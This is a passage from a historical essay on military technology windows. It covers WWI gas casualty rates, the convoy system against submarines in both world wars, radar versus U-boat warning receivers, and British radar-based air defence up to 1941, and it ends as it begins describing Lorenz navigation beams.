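| Ypres, 22 April 1915 (Joy's estimate) | 3,300–3,800 | about 800 | 21–24% |
| Ypres, 22 April 1915 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | about 5,000 | over 1,000 | about 20% |
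| Phosgene attack, 19 December 1915 | 1,069 | 120 | 11% |
| Two cloud attacks at Wulverghem, April and June 1916 | 1,124 | 184 | 16% |
| First mustard gas bombardment, July 1917 | 2,143 | 95 | 4% |
| All gases, British, July 1917 to November 1918 | 160,970 | 1,859 | 1.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Ypres figures are estimates, while those from July 1917 onwards cover only men who reached a casualty clearing station (a field hospital behind the lines) and so exclude anyone who died before getting there. Joy gives a death rate of 25 percent for the British in six cloud attacks between December 1915 and August 1916, well above the rates in the three attacks listed here. But even the lowest rate for a cloud attack is more than nine times the rate for the final period.

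Casualties rose mainly because gas reached more men. A cylinder attack needed the right wind and lasted less than an hour, whereas artillery could fire gas at any part of the front on almost any day. By the end of the war about half of all German shells contained gas. Mustard gas also kept injuring men long after a bombardment, and it caused about 77 percent of British gas casualties after July 1917. A few of these injuries may have been self-inflicted. In September 1917 a Canadian chemical adviser claimed that soldiers were exposing their eyes to the liquid to get away from the front.

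Deaths did not rise in proportion, because gas killed mostly through the lungs and by 1917 nearly every soldier had an effective mask. In Fitzgerald's table, the amount of mustard gas that is lethal to a man who breathes it for ten minutes is less than a third of the lethal amount of phosgene. Mustard gas evaporated slowly, which kept concentrations in the air low and also saved lives, but without masks many of the men hospitalized with burns would probably have died.

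## Submarines and the convoy in two world wars

The best defence against submarines was the centuries-old convoy, in which merchant ships sail together under the protection of warships. Newbolt (1931), in *Naval Operations*, the British official history, quotes an English bishop who wanted such escorts for boats going to Calais in 1513. Yet when Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in February 1917, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, took until late April to adopt convoys for ocean trade. In the Second World War Britain had convoys from the first week but was short of escorts and aircraft.

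### Why grouping ships works

Submarines in both wars were slow under water and could not see far, so they had to wait where ships were likely to pass. Grouping a hundred ships into two convoys, instead of sailing them separately, reduced a submarine's chances of a sighting from a hundred to two.

A convoy can be seen from farther away than a single ship, mainly because at least one of its ships is usually making smoke. The US Navy study *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike 1946, chapter "Convoying and Escorting of Shipping") estimated that a submarine would sight a lone ship at 6 miles on average and a 64-ship convoy at 23. The convoy is visible from about four times as far away, but submarines have one target to find instead of 64, so they make roughly one-sixteenth as many contacts. As a rule of thumb, the sighting range grows with the cube root of the number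 of ships, n, so the number of contacts is proportional to n^(1/3)/n, or n^(−2/3). A convoy of 30 ships would therefore be sighted about one-tenth as often as 30 ships sailing separately.

A submarine that finds a convoy can sink only a few ships before the rest have passed. If the convoy sails in several parallel columns, with ships 140 yards long following one another at intervals of 800 yards, a torpedo crossing one column has a 140/800 chance of hitting a ship. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to the side of the convoy, crosses about three columns, so its chance of a hit is 1 − (1 − 140/800)³, or 0.44. Adding columns on the far side doesn't change this chance, because the torpedo never reaches them.

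A small example combines these effects. Suppose a submarine has a one-in-ten chance of meeting any ship that crosses its patrol area alone, and sinks one ship per meeting on average. If thirty ships crossed separately, it would sink an average of three. If they sailed together, it would have about a three-in-ten chance of meeting them. Escorts would roughly halve its chance of getting into position to fire, but each salvo would sink about twice as many ships, so it would still sink one ship per meeting on average. The convoy would therefore lose an average of 0.3 ships instead of three.

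Real convoys did slightly worse than predicted. In early 1942, ships in American waters were lost at a rate of 4 percent a month in convoy, a fifth of the 20 percent rate for ships sailing alone. Sternhell and Thorndike suggest that the Germans were bringing in, on average, a second submarine for every convoy they found. But the central prediction held in their study of 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Each convoy lost about one ship, whether it had 20 ships or 60.

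Large convoys also make better use of escorts, because the perimeter grows more slowly than the number of ships inside it. A square formation with four times as many ships has a perimeter only about twice as long.

### The Admiralty's objections in 1917

Jellicoe (1920), in *The Crisis of the Naval War*, gives the shipping losses before and after he became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, in December 1916. Submarines and mines sank 111,000 tons in July of that year and 353,000 in October. Submarines alone sank 282,000 tons in January 1917. Germany began its unrestricted campaign on 1 February, and the loss to submarines rose to 464,000 tons that month, 506,000 in March and 831,000 in April. Jellicoe (1917) cabled Rear Admiral De Chair, who was in Washington to ask for help, that Britain had lost 55 ships in one week.

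Admiralty staff nevertheless advised ships to sail singly. A pamphlet of January 1917 argued that the more ships a convoy had, the better a submarine's chance of a successful attack. That was true of the convoy as a whole but not of each ship in it, and the pamphlet left out how seldom a submarine would find the convoy.

Other objections had more substance. A convoy had to move at the speed of its slowest ship, and it would crowd the port by arriving all at once. It might also lose several ships to a minefield that would have sunk only the first of a series of ships sailing alone. In February Jellicoe's staff asked the masters of cargo ships in the London docks how many vessels could keep formation. The masters said two, or possibly three, because the navy had taken many of their best officers and their engine rooms could not adjust speed finely.

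The shortage of escorts worried Jellicoe most. His staff estimated that the homeward Atlantic trade would need 81 destroyers or sloops (small, fairly fast warships) and the outward trade another 44. At the end of February he had 40. The main battle fleet had about a hundred destroyers, but he was unwilling to take many of them while the German fleet might come out to fight. Rear Admiral Alexander Duff, head of the Anti-Submarine Division, also believed that sailing in convoy would be more dangerous than sailing alone unless the convoy had a very high ratio of escorts to merchant ships.

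The Admiralty had also overestimated how many ships needed protection. Its weekly public statements counted every call by every coaster and short-sea trader of 300 tons or more, which gave about 2,500 arrivals and 2,500 departures a week. According to Newbolt, it published these inflated figures to discourage the enemy. But its own staff believed them and concluded that no navy could escort so much traffic. Commander Reginald Henderson, one of Duff's officers, checked the figures with the Ministry of Shipping and found that only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived or left each week. By late April the Admiralty estimated that a comprehensive convoy system would need about 70 destroyers, of which it could supply 20 to 30 at once.

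Meanwhile, at the request of the French, ships carrying coal to France began crossing the English Channel in groups on 7 February as an experiment, escorted by a few armed trawlers. In March and April they made 2,583 escorted crossings, and five ships were lost. Jellicoe thought the ships' small size and shallow draught had helped, which is plausible, but the same trade had suffered badly before the ships began crossing in groups.

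### Who forced the change?

On 25 April the War Cabinet decided that the prime minister, David Lloyd George, should visit the Admiralty and investigate its methods. The next day Duff recommended a comprehensive convoy system, and Jellicoe approved it on 27 April. Lloyd George visited on 30 April, after the decision had been made.

Many people later credited Lloyd George with imposing convoys on the navy. Duff's widow called this "only half the truth" in a letter to The Spectator, *The Convoy System* (1945). She wrote that her husband had proposed a comprehensive system and thought the War Cabinet's push for a partial one was folly. Jellicoe scorned the many people who claimed credit for convoys, most of whom, he said, knew nothing of the sea. In his account, the Admiralty began convoys as soon as it had the escorts.

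His own papers from that week make this hard to accept in full. In the cable to De Chair, sent on the day of Duff's recommendation, he said the only immediate remedy was many more patrol craft, although he also mentioned "new methods" that would take effect in July and were probably convoys. His memorandum of 27 April warned that Britain might starve but did not mention the system he had just approved.

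Newbolt's account is favourable to the admirals, but he may not have been free to criticise them. According to the National Maritime Museum's catalogue entry for *Typescript of chapter on convoy systems from the official history*, the chapter was "cancelled after representations by Lord Jellicoe and others". By contrast, *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023) credits Lloyd George with putting a railway statistician into the Admiralty in April 1917, because none of the admirals knew what was happening to ships at sea.

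The dates rule out an order from Lloyd George on 30 April as the cause, but not pressure from him, since Duff wrote only a day after the Cabinet had decided on the visit. Duff cited the rising losses, the success of the coal convoys and America's entry into the war on 6 April. By Newbolt's figures, the number of destroyers Britain could spare had hardly changed since January. A lack of escorts therefore explains why convoys spread slowly, but not why the Admiralty waited until late April to begin.

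American help also did more to spread convoys than to start them. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, holds that the influx of American destroyers and patrol craft allowed the Allies to revive convoying, but only six of those destroyers had orders to cross when the War Cabinet discussed convoys on 23 April. By June the base at Queenstown in Ireland, which had no modern destroyers in January, had 32, including the American ones.

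### The results by 1918

The first trial convoy reached Britain from Gibraltar after the middle of May, and its masters kept formation much better than the captains in London had predicted. The Admiralty at first escorted about 40 percent of homeward Atlantic trade, then 60, 80 and finally all of it. German submarines, or U-boats, turned to ships leaving Britain, so the navy began outward convoys in August. Submarines sank 226 ships of over 500 tons worldwide in April and 87 in September.

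A later naval staff study counted 83,958 escorted sailings in home waters during the unrestricted campaign. U-boats sank 257 escorted ships, or 0.3 percent of those sailings, and 1,500 ships sailing alone. The Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *The Submarine War* (1918), published just before the armistice, reported Admiralty figures of 433 losses among 75,722 convoyed ships, or about 0.6 percent. The staff study left out small ships and distant waters, which may explain part of the difference.

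The figure of 1,500 cannot show by itself how much safer convoys were, because it is a total rather than a rate and includes the worst months, when there were hardly any ocean convoys. The Admiralty put the loss rate before convoys at 10 percent, which would mean the rate fell at least tenfold, but other anti-submarine measures were also improving over the same period.

Newbolt describes losses as serious until October 1917. If the vulnerability window ran from 1 February until then, it lasted about eight months, and the Admiralty spent the first 85 days deciding. He also notes that new ships did not outnumber losses until March 1918, and ending the window there would make it thirteen months. Counting from the heavy losses of October 1916 would add about four months to either figure.

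### Escorts and wolf packs, 1939–1941

Britain began convoys within days of the outbreak of war in 1939. At first it escorted them only through waters that U-boats could easily reach. After Germany captured the French Atlantic ports in 1940, U-boats could patrol much farther out, and the Allies needed escorts for the whole crossing. According to Stillion and Clark, the Allies had these escorts by the end of 1941, when monthly losses had dropped below 100,000 tons.

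Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, tried to overcome convoys with groups of submarines called wolf packs. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he placed submarines in a line across a shipping route and moved the line by radio as intelligence came in. The first to see a convoy followed it and reported its course and speed while the others gathered. This partly offset the disadvantage of having so few targets to find. Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that a pack of ten effective submarines attacking every convoy would have made sailing in convoy as dangerous as sailing alone.

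Packs seldom did that well, partly because their radio reports revealed their positions. From 1941 the Allies fitted ships with receivers that could find the direction of a U-boat's transmission, so a convoy could turn away and its escorts could force the submarine to dive. More escorts also meant fewer losses. In pack attacks of 1941 and 1942, U-boats sank an average of 0.88 ships each when a convoy had one to four escorts, and 0.34 when it had ten to fifteen.

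### The American coast, 1942

The United States had helped escort Atlantic convoys before it entered the war, but it had no convoys for the tankers and freighters along its own coast. Dönitz sent about a dozen U-boats there, almost half of those he had at sea. From January 1942 they sank ships within sight of New Jersey and Long Island, and Allied shipping losses rose to their highest level of the war. During these months, lone ships in American waters were lost at a rate of 20 percent a month.

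One explanation is that Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, resisted coastal convoys. He and his staff considered a weakly escorted convoy worse than none, although the British had learned otherwise in 1917. His defenders reply that he had almost nothing to escort them with. The navy had entered the war with few anti-submarine vessels on the East Coast, and it needed its other escorts for troopships, Atlantic convoys and the Pacific.

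Both explanations are partly right. The navy began coastal convoys in May, and losses off the East Coast fell almost as fast as they had risen. Yet Stillion and Clark report that the escorts had no radar, sonar or effective anti-submarine weapons until the end of the year, and that they sank few U-boats. Poorly equipped escorts were therefore enough, and King was wrong to wait for strong ones. But nobody has shown that the navy could have found enough escorts in January, even poor ones. The window on this coast lasted about four months, and a navy more willing to improvise could probably have shortened it, but not closed it immediately.

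*Ocean Convoys*, a chapter of one of the US Navy's administrative histories, recommends balancing the use of convoys with routing lone ships around danger.

### The air gap, 1942–1943

Once the American coast was better defended, the U-boats concentrated on the middle of the Atlantic, which aircraft from Newfoundland, Iceland and the British Isles could not easily reach. Sailors called this area the air gap. Aircraft could protect a convoy without sinking a submarine, by forcing it to dive. Diving cut its speed from about 15 knots to between 3 and 5, too slow to keep up with the convoy.

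Sternhell and Thorndike measured the effect of air cover on convoys that U-boats were already following between August and December 1942. U-boats torpedoed an average of 0.60 ships per day on the 38 days with air cover and 1.75 on the 43 days without it. The packs were of similar size, so aircraft seem to have prevented about two-thirds of the losses while making an average of only four flights a day.

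The table shows how the main North Atlantic convoys fared from August 1942 to January 1943, when 80 to 110 U-boats were operating there.

| Convoy series | Direction and speed | Convoys | Ships | Convoys sighted by U-boats | Ships sunk | Share of ships sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HX | Eastbound, 9½ knots | 23 | 923 | 8 (35%) | 12 | 1.3% |
| SC | Eastbound, 7 knots | 24 | 991 | 14 (58%) | 45 | 4.5% |
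| ON | Westbound, 9½ knots | 24 | 897 | 11 (46%) | 29 | 3.2% |
| ONS | Westbound, 7 knots | 23 | 836 | 11 (48%) | 31 | 3.7% |
| All four | | 94 | 3,647 | 44 (47%) | 117 | 3.2% |

U-boats never saw more than half of these convoys, even in one of the worst periods of the war. Speed made a large difference eastbound but little westbound. Sternhell and Thorndike think air cover was the reason. Eastbound convoys took a more northerly route, closer to Iceland, and aircraft made 40 attacks on U-boats near them, compared with five near the westbound ones. A U-boat that kept having to dive could still catch a convoy moving at 7 knots but often could not catch one moving at 9½.

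In the spring of 1943 the Allies closed the gap with long-range Liberator bombers and small aircraft carriers that sailed with the convoys. As late as February and March, Fisher points out in *Numbers are Essential*, wolf packs had won several dramatic victories, even against elite escort groups. The Allies had been destroying about 14 U-boats a month since January. In May they destroyed 40, and towards the end of the month the Germans conceded defeat in the North Atlantic.

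Historians disagree about how much the sinking of U-boats mattered. Stillion and Clark argue that it contributed little to the fall in shipping losses, because the tonnage sunk per U-boat dropped in mid-1941 and stayed low, while U-boat losses remained small until the spring of 1943. This is good evidence that convoys and escorts limited the damage by hindering U-boat attacks. But Dönitz had accepted poor returns for nearly two years before he withdrew in May 1943, so the U-boat losses of that month better explain his decision. They were more than the Germans would bear, and they closed the U-boats' window of advantage. It had lasted about two and a half years, counting from the first big wolf-pack successes in the autumn of 1940.

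### Radar against U-boat receivers

U-boats of this period were surface vessels that could dive, and they travelled mostly on the surface at night. Radar let aircraft find them in the dark by sending out radio pulses and detecting the echoes. An echo has to travel back to the aircraft and weakens very quickly with distance, so a receiver on the submarine picked up a far stronger signal after the pulse's one-way trip. A U-boat could therefore detect the aircraft first and dive, but only if its receiver covered the radar's frequency.

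The British had a radar small enough for aircraft and escorts by mid-1940 and were using it well by the spring of 1941. Stillion and Clark place it in the L band, the lowest of the three frequency ranges in this contest. U-boat commanders noticed that more aircraft were attacking them but did not know why until the Germans recovered a crashed British aircraft off France. The first warning receivers reached U-boats in mid-1942. Crews had to set them up on the bridge, with a cable running down through the hatch, and take them in before an emergency dive, so many commanders preferred not to use them. When better receivers arrived and crews used them, U-boat losses fell.

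The Allies then moved to the higher-frequency S band, which the existing receivers could not detect. Aircraft began using S-band radar against U-boats early in 1943, and the Germans had a working receiver for it that autumn. The Allies moved up again, to the X band, and by mid-1944 the Germans had a receiver for that too, called Tunis.

Each advance was useful for less time than the one before. More than a year passed between the first skilled use of L-band radar and the first receivers that could detect it, but for S-band radar the gap was well under a year. Stillion and Clark regard such shrinking gaps as a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted, particularly once an improvement takes longer to develop than it stays useful. The X band was also close to the practical limit, because radar waves of higher frequency fade too quickly in air to search a wide area.

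Even with a good receiver, a U-boat that dived at every warning lost speed and time, a form of virtual attrition. The Germans' more promising answer was to stay under water. In 1944 they introduced the snorkel, a tube that let a submarine run its diesel engines and charge its batteries while submerged. Radar could find a snorkel much less easily than a whole hull. The Germans also developed a way of compressing radio messages into bursts too short for direction finders to locate easily. Stillion and Clark believe that together these measures would have almost ended the Allies' ability to find U-boats. But by late 1944 Allied bombing was wrecking German industry and the German army was in retreat, so the U-boats did not regain the advantage they might have had.

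### What convoys cost, and why Japan did without

The Admiralty had been right in 1917 that convoys wasted shipping. Sternhell and Thorndike measured the waste on American coastal convoys in June 1943. The ships spent 43 percent of their time in port, and 46 percent of that was waiting for a convoy to form. They spent the other 57 percent at sea, where they could have saved 19 percent of the time by sailing alone at their own speed. Together, these delays took up about 31 percent of the ships' time, so they carried only 69 percent of the cargo they could have carried alone. Stillion and Clark apply this figure to traffic between the United States and Europe, but it comes from small coastal convoys that sailed about every five days, and the loss on the long Atlantic crossing could have been different.

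Whether convoys are worth the delay depends on how long the war lasts. If losses per month at sea are 4 percent in convoy and 20 percent alone, the lone ships carry more cargo at first because they don't have to wait. After about three months, so many have sunk that the convoyed ships carry more each month. The convoyed ships catch up in total cargo after six or seven months. A government that expects a short war could therefore reasonably do without convoys.

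Japan faced American submarines with too few merchant ships and, according to Stillion and Clark, did not consider the threat significant. It did convoy some of its shipping, although they say it did not. American records of attacks on 2,342 Japanese merchant ships or groups of ships show that 1,222 were single ships and most of the rest were groups of two to four. Even these small groups helped. An attacked ship had a 23 percent chance of being sunk if it was alone and about 11 percent if it was in a group of four. But the groups were too small to gain much from the geometry that protected Atlantic convoys of 30 or 60 ships. Limiting its use of convoys saved Japan some carrying capacity at the start of the war, but at the American loss rates, convoys would have made up for that capacity in about a sixth of the war's 44 months.

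## Bombers and radar-based air defence, 1917–1941

On 13 June 1917, German Gotha aeroplanes bombed London in daylight and killed 162 people. Unlike the Admiralty, which was reviving the convoy that year, London's defenders had no old method to revive. Britain was ready when daylight bombers came in force in the summer of 1940, but for most of the following winter its defences could do very little against night bombers.

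### The defences of 1918 and their disappearance

The army gathered fighters, guns and searchlights around London, and the Germans soon switched to night raids. By the armistice the home defences had 16 fighter squadrons, 480 anti-aircraft guns and 706 searchlights. According to *Retrenchment and Air Defence*, a chapter of the British official history of home defence, they had brought down about one in twenty of the attackers that came within reach. A new system of central control came into use only after the raids had ended.

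The government then dismantled nearly all of this. By the end of 1920, London had no guns or searchlights defending it, and no fighter squadron was assigned to home defence. Planning resumed in 1922 with France as the hypothetical enemy, because it had the only strong air force within range. A plan of February 1923 put a belt of fighters about 15 miles deep around London, well back from the coast, so that they could climb while the bombers flew inland. Listening devices on the coast and observers further inland would give warning. A revision in 1924 led to the Observer Corps, whose volunteers reported aircraft over land.

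### Why the bomber would get through

Fighters need enough warning to take off, climb and reach the bombers. If this takes t minutes and the bombers fly at v miles an hour, the warning has to come when the bombers are at least vt/60 miles from the meeting point. The table assumes that fighters need 20 minutes, that they meet the bombers over London, and that the coast is 50 miles from London.

| Period | Bomber speed | Time from the coast to London | Distance from London when the warning must come |
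|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 80 mph | 38 minutes | 27 miles |
| Early 1930s | 160 mph | 19 minutes | 53 miles |
| 1940 | 250 mph | 12 minutes | 83 miles |

The real times varied with the type of fighter and the height of the raid, but over the years commanders had to act earlier. In 1918 a commander could wait until the raiders crossed the coast. *Disarmament and Rearmament*, the next chapter of the official history, explains that by the early 1930s he had to give the order while they were still out at sea, where no observer could see them.

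The most promising remedy was a curved concrete wall, up to 200 feet long, that focused engine noise onto microphones. In 1932 one of these acoustic mirrors detected aircraft 30 miles away. But sound takes over two minutes to travel that far, and a bomber flying at 160 mph covers another six miles in that time. The trials as a whole were disappointing. The alternative was to keep fighters in the air whenever a raid was possible, which would soon have worn out the squadrons.

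Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and senior member of the government, was therefore right about the technology of the day when he warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". The government hoped to deter an attack by threatening one of its own. Its 1935 expansion plan provided for 70 bomber squadrons at home and only 35 fighter squadrons.

### Daventry and Chain Home

British radar came out of an inquiry about death rays. In January 1935 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could damage an approaching aircraft or harm its crew. Watson-Watt replied that they could not, but that they might show where the aircraft was. He had been measuring the height of the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that reflects radio waves, by timing the echo of a radio pulse, and an aircraft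 might return an echo too. A scientific committee under Henry Tizard took up the idea, and Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, who ran the air force's research, asked for evidence that it would work.

Watson-Watt's team gave a demonstration on 26 February. They had no suitable pulse transmitter, so they used the continuous beam of the radio station at Daventry, in the English Midlands, and set up a receiver six miles away. A Heyford bomber flew back and forth at 6,000 feet, not always on the planned line. One run was disappointing, but on the other three the receiver picked up clear echoes at up to eight miles.

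An aircraft could fly eight miles in only three minutes, but detection at that range was enough for Dowding to recommend more money. Pulses also let operators measure an aircraft's distance, which is half the echo's travel time multiplied by the speed of light. An echo from 80 miles away returns in less than a thousandth of a second. By July an experimental station on the Suffolk coast could follow an aircraft to 25 miles and sometimes detect one at 40. Before the end of the year the government approved five stations, the first of about twenty that would cover the coast from the Tyne to Southampton.

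Building the Chain Home stations took longer than expected, mainly because of the tall masts, and the air force had to postpone a large exercise in the autumn of 1936. By the summer of 1940, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System*, there were 20 Chain Home stations and 30 smaller ones, called Chain Home Low, to detect aircraft flying below 1,000 feet.

### The Biggin Hill trials

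A fighter pilot needs to know where a bomber will be when he reaches it, so even an accurate report of its current position is not enough. In 1936, before the radar chain was ready, the air force began trials of controlled interception at Biggin Hill, south-east of London, at Tizard's urging.

Tizard suggested a rule for choosing the fighter's course. The controller draws a line from the fighter to the bomber and measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course. He then sends the fighter at the same angle on the same side of the line. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed meet at the far corner, and a faster fighter gets there early. If the bomber is 40 miles away and its course is 30 degrees off the line, each aircraft flies about 23 miles, which takes five and a half minutes at 250 mph. If the bomber turns, the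 controller measures again.

The trials also greatly increased the speed and accuracy with which ground stations could locate a fighter from its radio signals, according to Marconi Radar History's *Military Early Days*. Reports from the radar stations often disagreed. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* says that a group Watson-Watt set up in 1937 worked with the air force to develop the "filter room", where staff compared the reports before passing them on.

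### One interception, step by step

Dowding became the first head of Fighter Command in July 1936 and combined these parts into what people later called the Dowding system. His official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (Dowding, 1946), describes how it worked.

The Chain Home stations, about 30 miles apart, detected aircraft at an average range of 80 miles, 19 minutes before German bombers flying at 250 mph would reach the coast. They telephoned each formation's position to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters, north-west of London, where staff removed duplicate reports and decided whether the aircraft were hostile. To identify British aircraft, they had liaison officers who knew which ones were out, and from 1940 many of these aircraft carried a device that altered their radar echo.

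The filter room telephones the track to the operations rooms of the command, the regional group and the local sector at the same time. In each room, plotters mark the track on a large map with counters in three colours, one for each five-minute period. They remove the counters after 15 minutes so that nobody acts on old positions. Once the raid crosses the coast, the Chain Home stations can no longer follow it, and the Observer Corps takes over the tracking.

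The group commander decides which sector should meet the raid and with how many fighters, and the sector commander chooses the squadrons. Pilots at "readiness" can take off within five minutes, and those at "stand-by" within two. If filtering and the decision take four minutes, pilots at readiness have about ten minutes to climb before the raid reaches the coast. Squadrons at 20 minutes' notice would still be on the ground when the raid was 20 miles inland.

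Selected fighters automatically transmitted a radio signal for 15 seconds of every minute. Two or three ground stations took bearings on the signal, and the fighter was where the bearings crossed. The sector controller could then see both the British fighters and the German aircraft on his map, and he guided the fighters with short orders. "Vector 230" meant a course of 230 degrees, and "Angels 18" meant 18,000 feet. When the Germans began to listen in, Dowding had his controllers understate the height by 3,000 feet, and some German fighters that dived on a British patrol were attacked from above.

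In daylight, the controller only has to bring the fighters within four or five miles of the bombers, because the pilots can see them from there.

### The test of summer 1940

Germany needed control of the air before it could invade, so its air force had to destroy or paralyse Fighter Command. Dowding dates the start of the battle to 10 July, when he had 59 squadrons, many of them tired or incomplete after the fighting in France.

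On 15 August 1940 the Germans flew about 1,800 sorties (flights by single aircraft) and lost about 75 aircraft, or 4 percent of sorties. Fighter Command lost about 34. The Germans sent two of the raids from Scandinavia to the north of England because they assumed it was short of fighters. Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations* describes how radar detected these raids far out at sea. The raiders' losses were so heavy that the Germans did not try it again.

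The largest German effort came on 15 September. Dowding reports that guns and fighters destroyed 185 aircraft that day, but German records later showed a loss of about 60. He had tried to count only certain victories, but several pilots often fired at the same bomber, and more than one could claim it. Over the whole battle Germany lost about 1,700 to 1,900 aircraft and Fighter Command about 1,000. By the end of September the Germans could no longer accept their daytime bomber losses, and a month later they stopped trying to wear down Fighter Command.

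This clearly meets the definition of an effective defence, but the margin was small. Training a fighter pilot took about a year, and by September Dowding was stripping quiet squadrons of experienced pilots to keep the others fighting. The fighter airfields were seriously damaged, and he thought it lucky that the Germans changed targets before they noticed the damage. The Germans also bombed radar stations on the south coast and badly damaged three, but the worst hit was working again, at reduced efficiency, in about two weeks.

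The system also had weaknesses. Its south-western part was unfinished because planners had expected bombers to come from Germany rather than from captured airfields in France. Radar estimates of a raid's size could be wrong by a factor of four or five. In October many fighters carrying bombs flew so high that the warning came too late or not at all. Dowding therefore had to keep patrols in the air, a waste of effort that radar was meant to prevent.

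### Night bombers, 1940–1941

At night a pilot could see a bomber from four miles away only if a searchlight was holding it. Otherwise the controller had to bring him within one or two hundred yards of the bomber, on the same course, and neither the Observer Corps nor the radio fixes were accurate enough for that.

Searchlights had worked in 1918, but their crews aimed them by sound, which takes about 16 seconds to reach the ground from a bomber at 18,000 feet. At 250 mph, the bomber flies more than a mile in that time. In June 1940, when the first raiders came in at 8,000 to 12,000 feet, the defences shot down six in one night. The Germans then flew higher, and the searchlights became almost useless.

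From 7 September London was the main target, and bombers attacked it every night but one for the next eight weeks. Sholto Douglas replaced Dowding in November. *Air Operations by Fighter Command* (Douglas, 1948) gives the number of aircraft his gunners and fighter crews claimed to have shot down. These claims were probably too high, as the daylight claims were.

| Period or raid | German sorties | Aircraft the defences claimed | Share |
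|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 1940 | about 16,000 | 79 | 0.5% |
| Coventry, 14 November 1940 | nearly 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| London, 10 May 1941 | over 500 | 28 | about 5% |
| Two moonlit nights, July 1941 | about 170 | 11 | 6% |
| Merseyside, 1 November 1941 | about 50 | 6 | 12% |

A crew that faces a 0.5 percent risk on each flight has an 86 percent chance of surviving thirty flights. If the risk is 5 percent, the chance is 21 percent.

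The remedy needed two new kinds of radar. The first, known as AI (airborne interception), was small enough to carry in a fighter. Its range was at most about three and a half miles and never more than the fighter's own height, because echoes from the ground hid anything farther away. Controllers on the ground therefore still had to guide the fighter to within about three miles of the bomber, at nearly the same height. They first tried to do this with radar sets borrowed from anti-aircraft guns. The first fighters with AI, converted Blenheim bombers, were too slow to catch many of the raiders. In their faster replacement, the Beaufighter, something failed in nine cases out of ten before the crew could intercept a bomber.

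The second was ground-controlled interception radar, or GCI, which reached the squadrons early in 1941. Its aerial rotated, and a screen showed the controller the bomber and the fighter together, over land as well as sea, so he no longer had to combine two separate and inaccurate plots. In March the defences claimed 43 night bombers, 22 of them shot down by fighters. Aircraft using airborne interception (AI) radar accounted for half of those 22.

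Radar explains only part of the improvement. On 10 May, the defenders' most successful night, single-engined fighters without radar searched for bombers in bright moonlight and made 19 of the 28 claims. The defenders also interfered with the radio beams that German crews depended on to find their targets, and Douglas thought that this did as much good as any other defence until March.

The heavy raids stopped after 11 May 1941, mainly because Germany was moving its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Douglas was sure he would soon have inflicted losses too heavy for the raids to continue, but he conceded that the losses so far would not have stopped them. The night window therefore has no closing date. Counting from 7 September 1940, it lasted at least 246 days. *The Night Offensive Against British Industry and Communications*, another chapter of the official history, ends the campaign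 on 16 May, which would make it at least 251 days.

### Why Britain was ready and Germany was not

Britain had more than five years to prepare between the Daventry experiment and the Battle of Britain, and it used them because it feared air raids. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, argues that memories of the First World War raids on London gave British scientists and officers a single goal. Germany's leaders planned short offensive wars, and its engineers worked on warning, navigation and other uses of radar without giving priority to any one use. German units passed radar reports to their own fighters, but no central organisation collected the reports and directed the response.

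This explanation fits the evidence well, although British policy was less single-minded than it implies, since the government was planning two bomber squadrons for every fighter squadron. Radar needed little money that could have gone to bombers. The two Chain Home networks had cost about £5 million by the end of 1940, according to Brow's figures, or half the price of a battleship. Britain also had ample warning, because German rearmament was visible from 1934. Germany faced no threat to its cities on the same scale when its radar programme began.

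The Germans also failed to discover what the British had built. In the summer of 1939 they sent an airship along the coast to listen for radar signals, but its receivers covered the short wavelengths that German sets used. The Germans did detect Chain Home's 12-metre signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that these came from radar. A German intelligence survey of British air power in July 1940 did not mention radar.

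### Did organisation matter more than the device?

Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* says that victory depended on radar and that no other country had worked to develop it between the wars. It is wrong about other countries, since Germany had good radar in 1938. Jordan gives more credit to the steady development of British air defence throughout the interwar years. The comparison with Germany seems to support him, because Britain had the better defence even though Brow considers the German sets technically better.

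The German sets, however, gave less warning of bombers than Britain's Chain Home stations. Brow calls the German sets longer-ranged, but gives the Freya, their main early-warning radar, a range of 40 to 75 kilometres. That is at most 47 miles, or 11 minutes' warning of a 250 mph bomber, compared with 19 minutes from an average Chain Home station. Germany therefore lacked Britain's warning range as well as its organisation.

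Two comparisons within Britain count against the claim that organisation mattered more. In 1932 the country already had a fighter zone, a central command and the beginnings of the Observer Corps, but even a complete version of that system could not have protected London without early warning. In the autumn of 1940 the same organisation was defeating the bombers by day but claiming only one in two hundred of them by night.

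Organisation took longer to build than radar. The plan behind the Dowding system dated from 1923, twelve years before the Daventry experiment. If Dowding had needed to create the commands, observers and telephone network after 1935, British radar might have been as scattered as Germany's. For night defence, the equipment came before the trained staff. The air force had worked on airborne radar since 1936, with interruptions, but gave priority to day fighters. When the new sets arrived, Douglas was short of controllers and radar operators trained to use them.

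## Radio navigation and radar jamming, 1940–1944

In the autumn of 1940, British night fighters were shooting down very few German bombers, and British scientists were trying to stop the bombers from finding their targets. German crews navigated by radio beams, which a ground transmitter in Britain might be able to disrupt. From 1942 the RAF did most of the night bombing, and each side tried to jam or deceive the other's radar as well as its navigation.

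### How two beams marked a target

In the 1930s, airliners used the German Lorenz system to find runways in bad weather. A ground transmitter sent out two slightly diverging beams on the same frequency, with Morse dots in the left beam and dashes in the right. In the narrow strip where they overlapped, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes and the pilot heard a steady note. If he drifted to one side, he heard dots or dashes and knew which way to turn.

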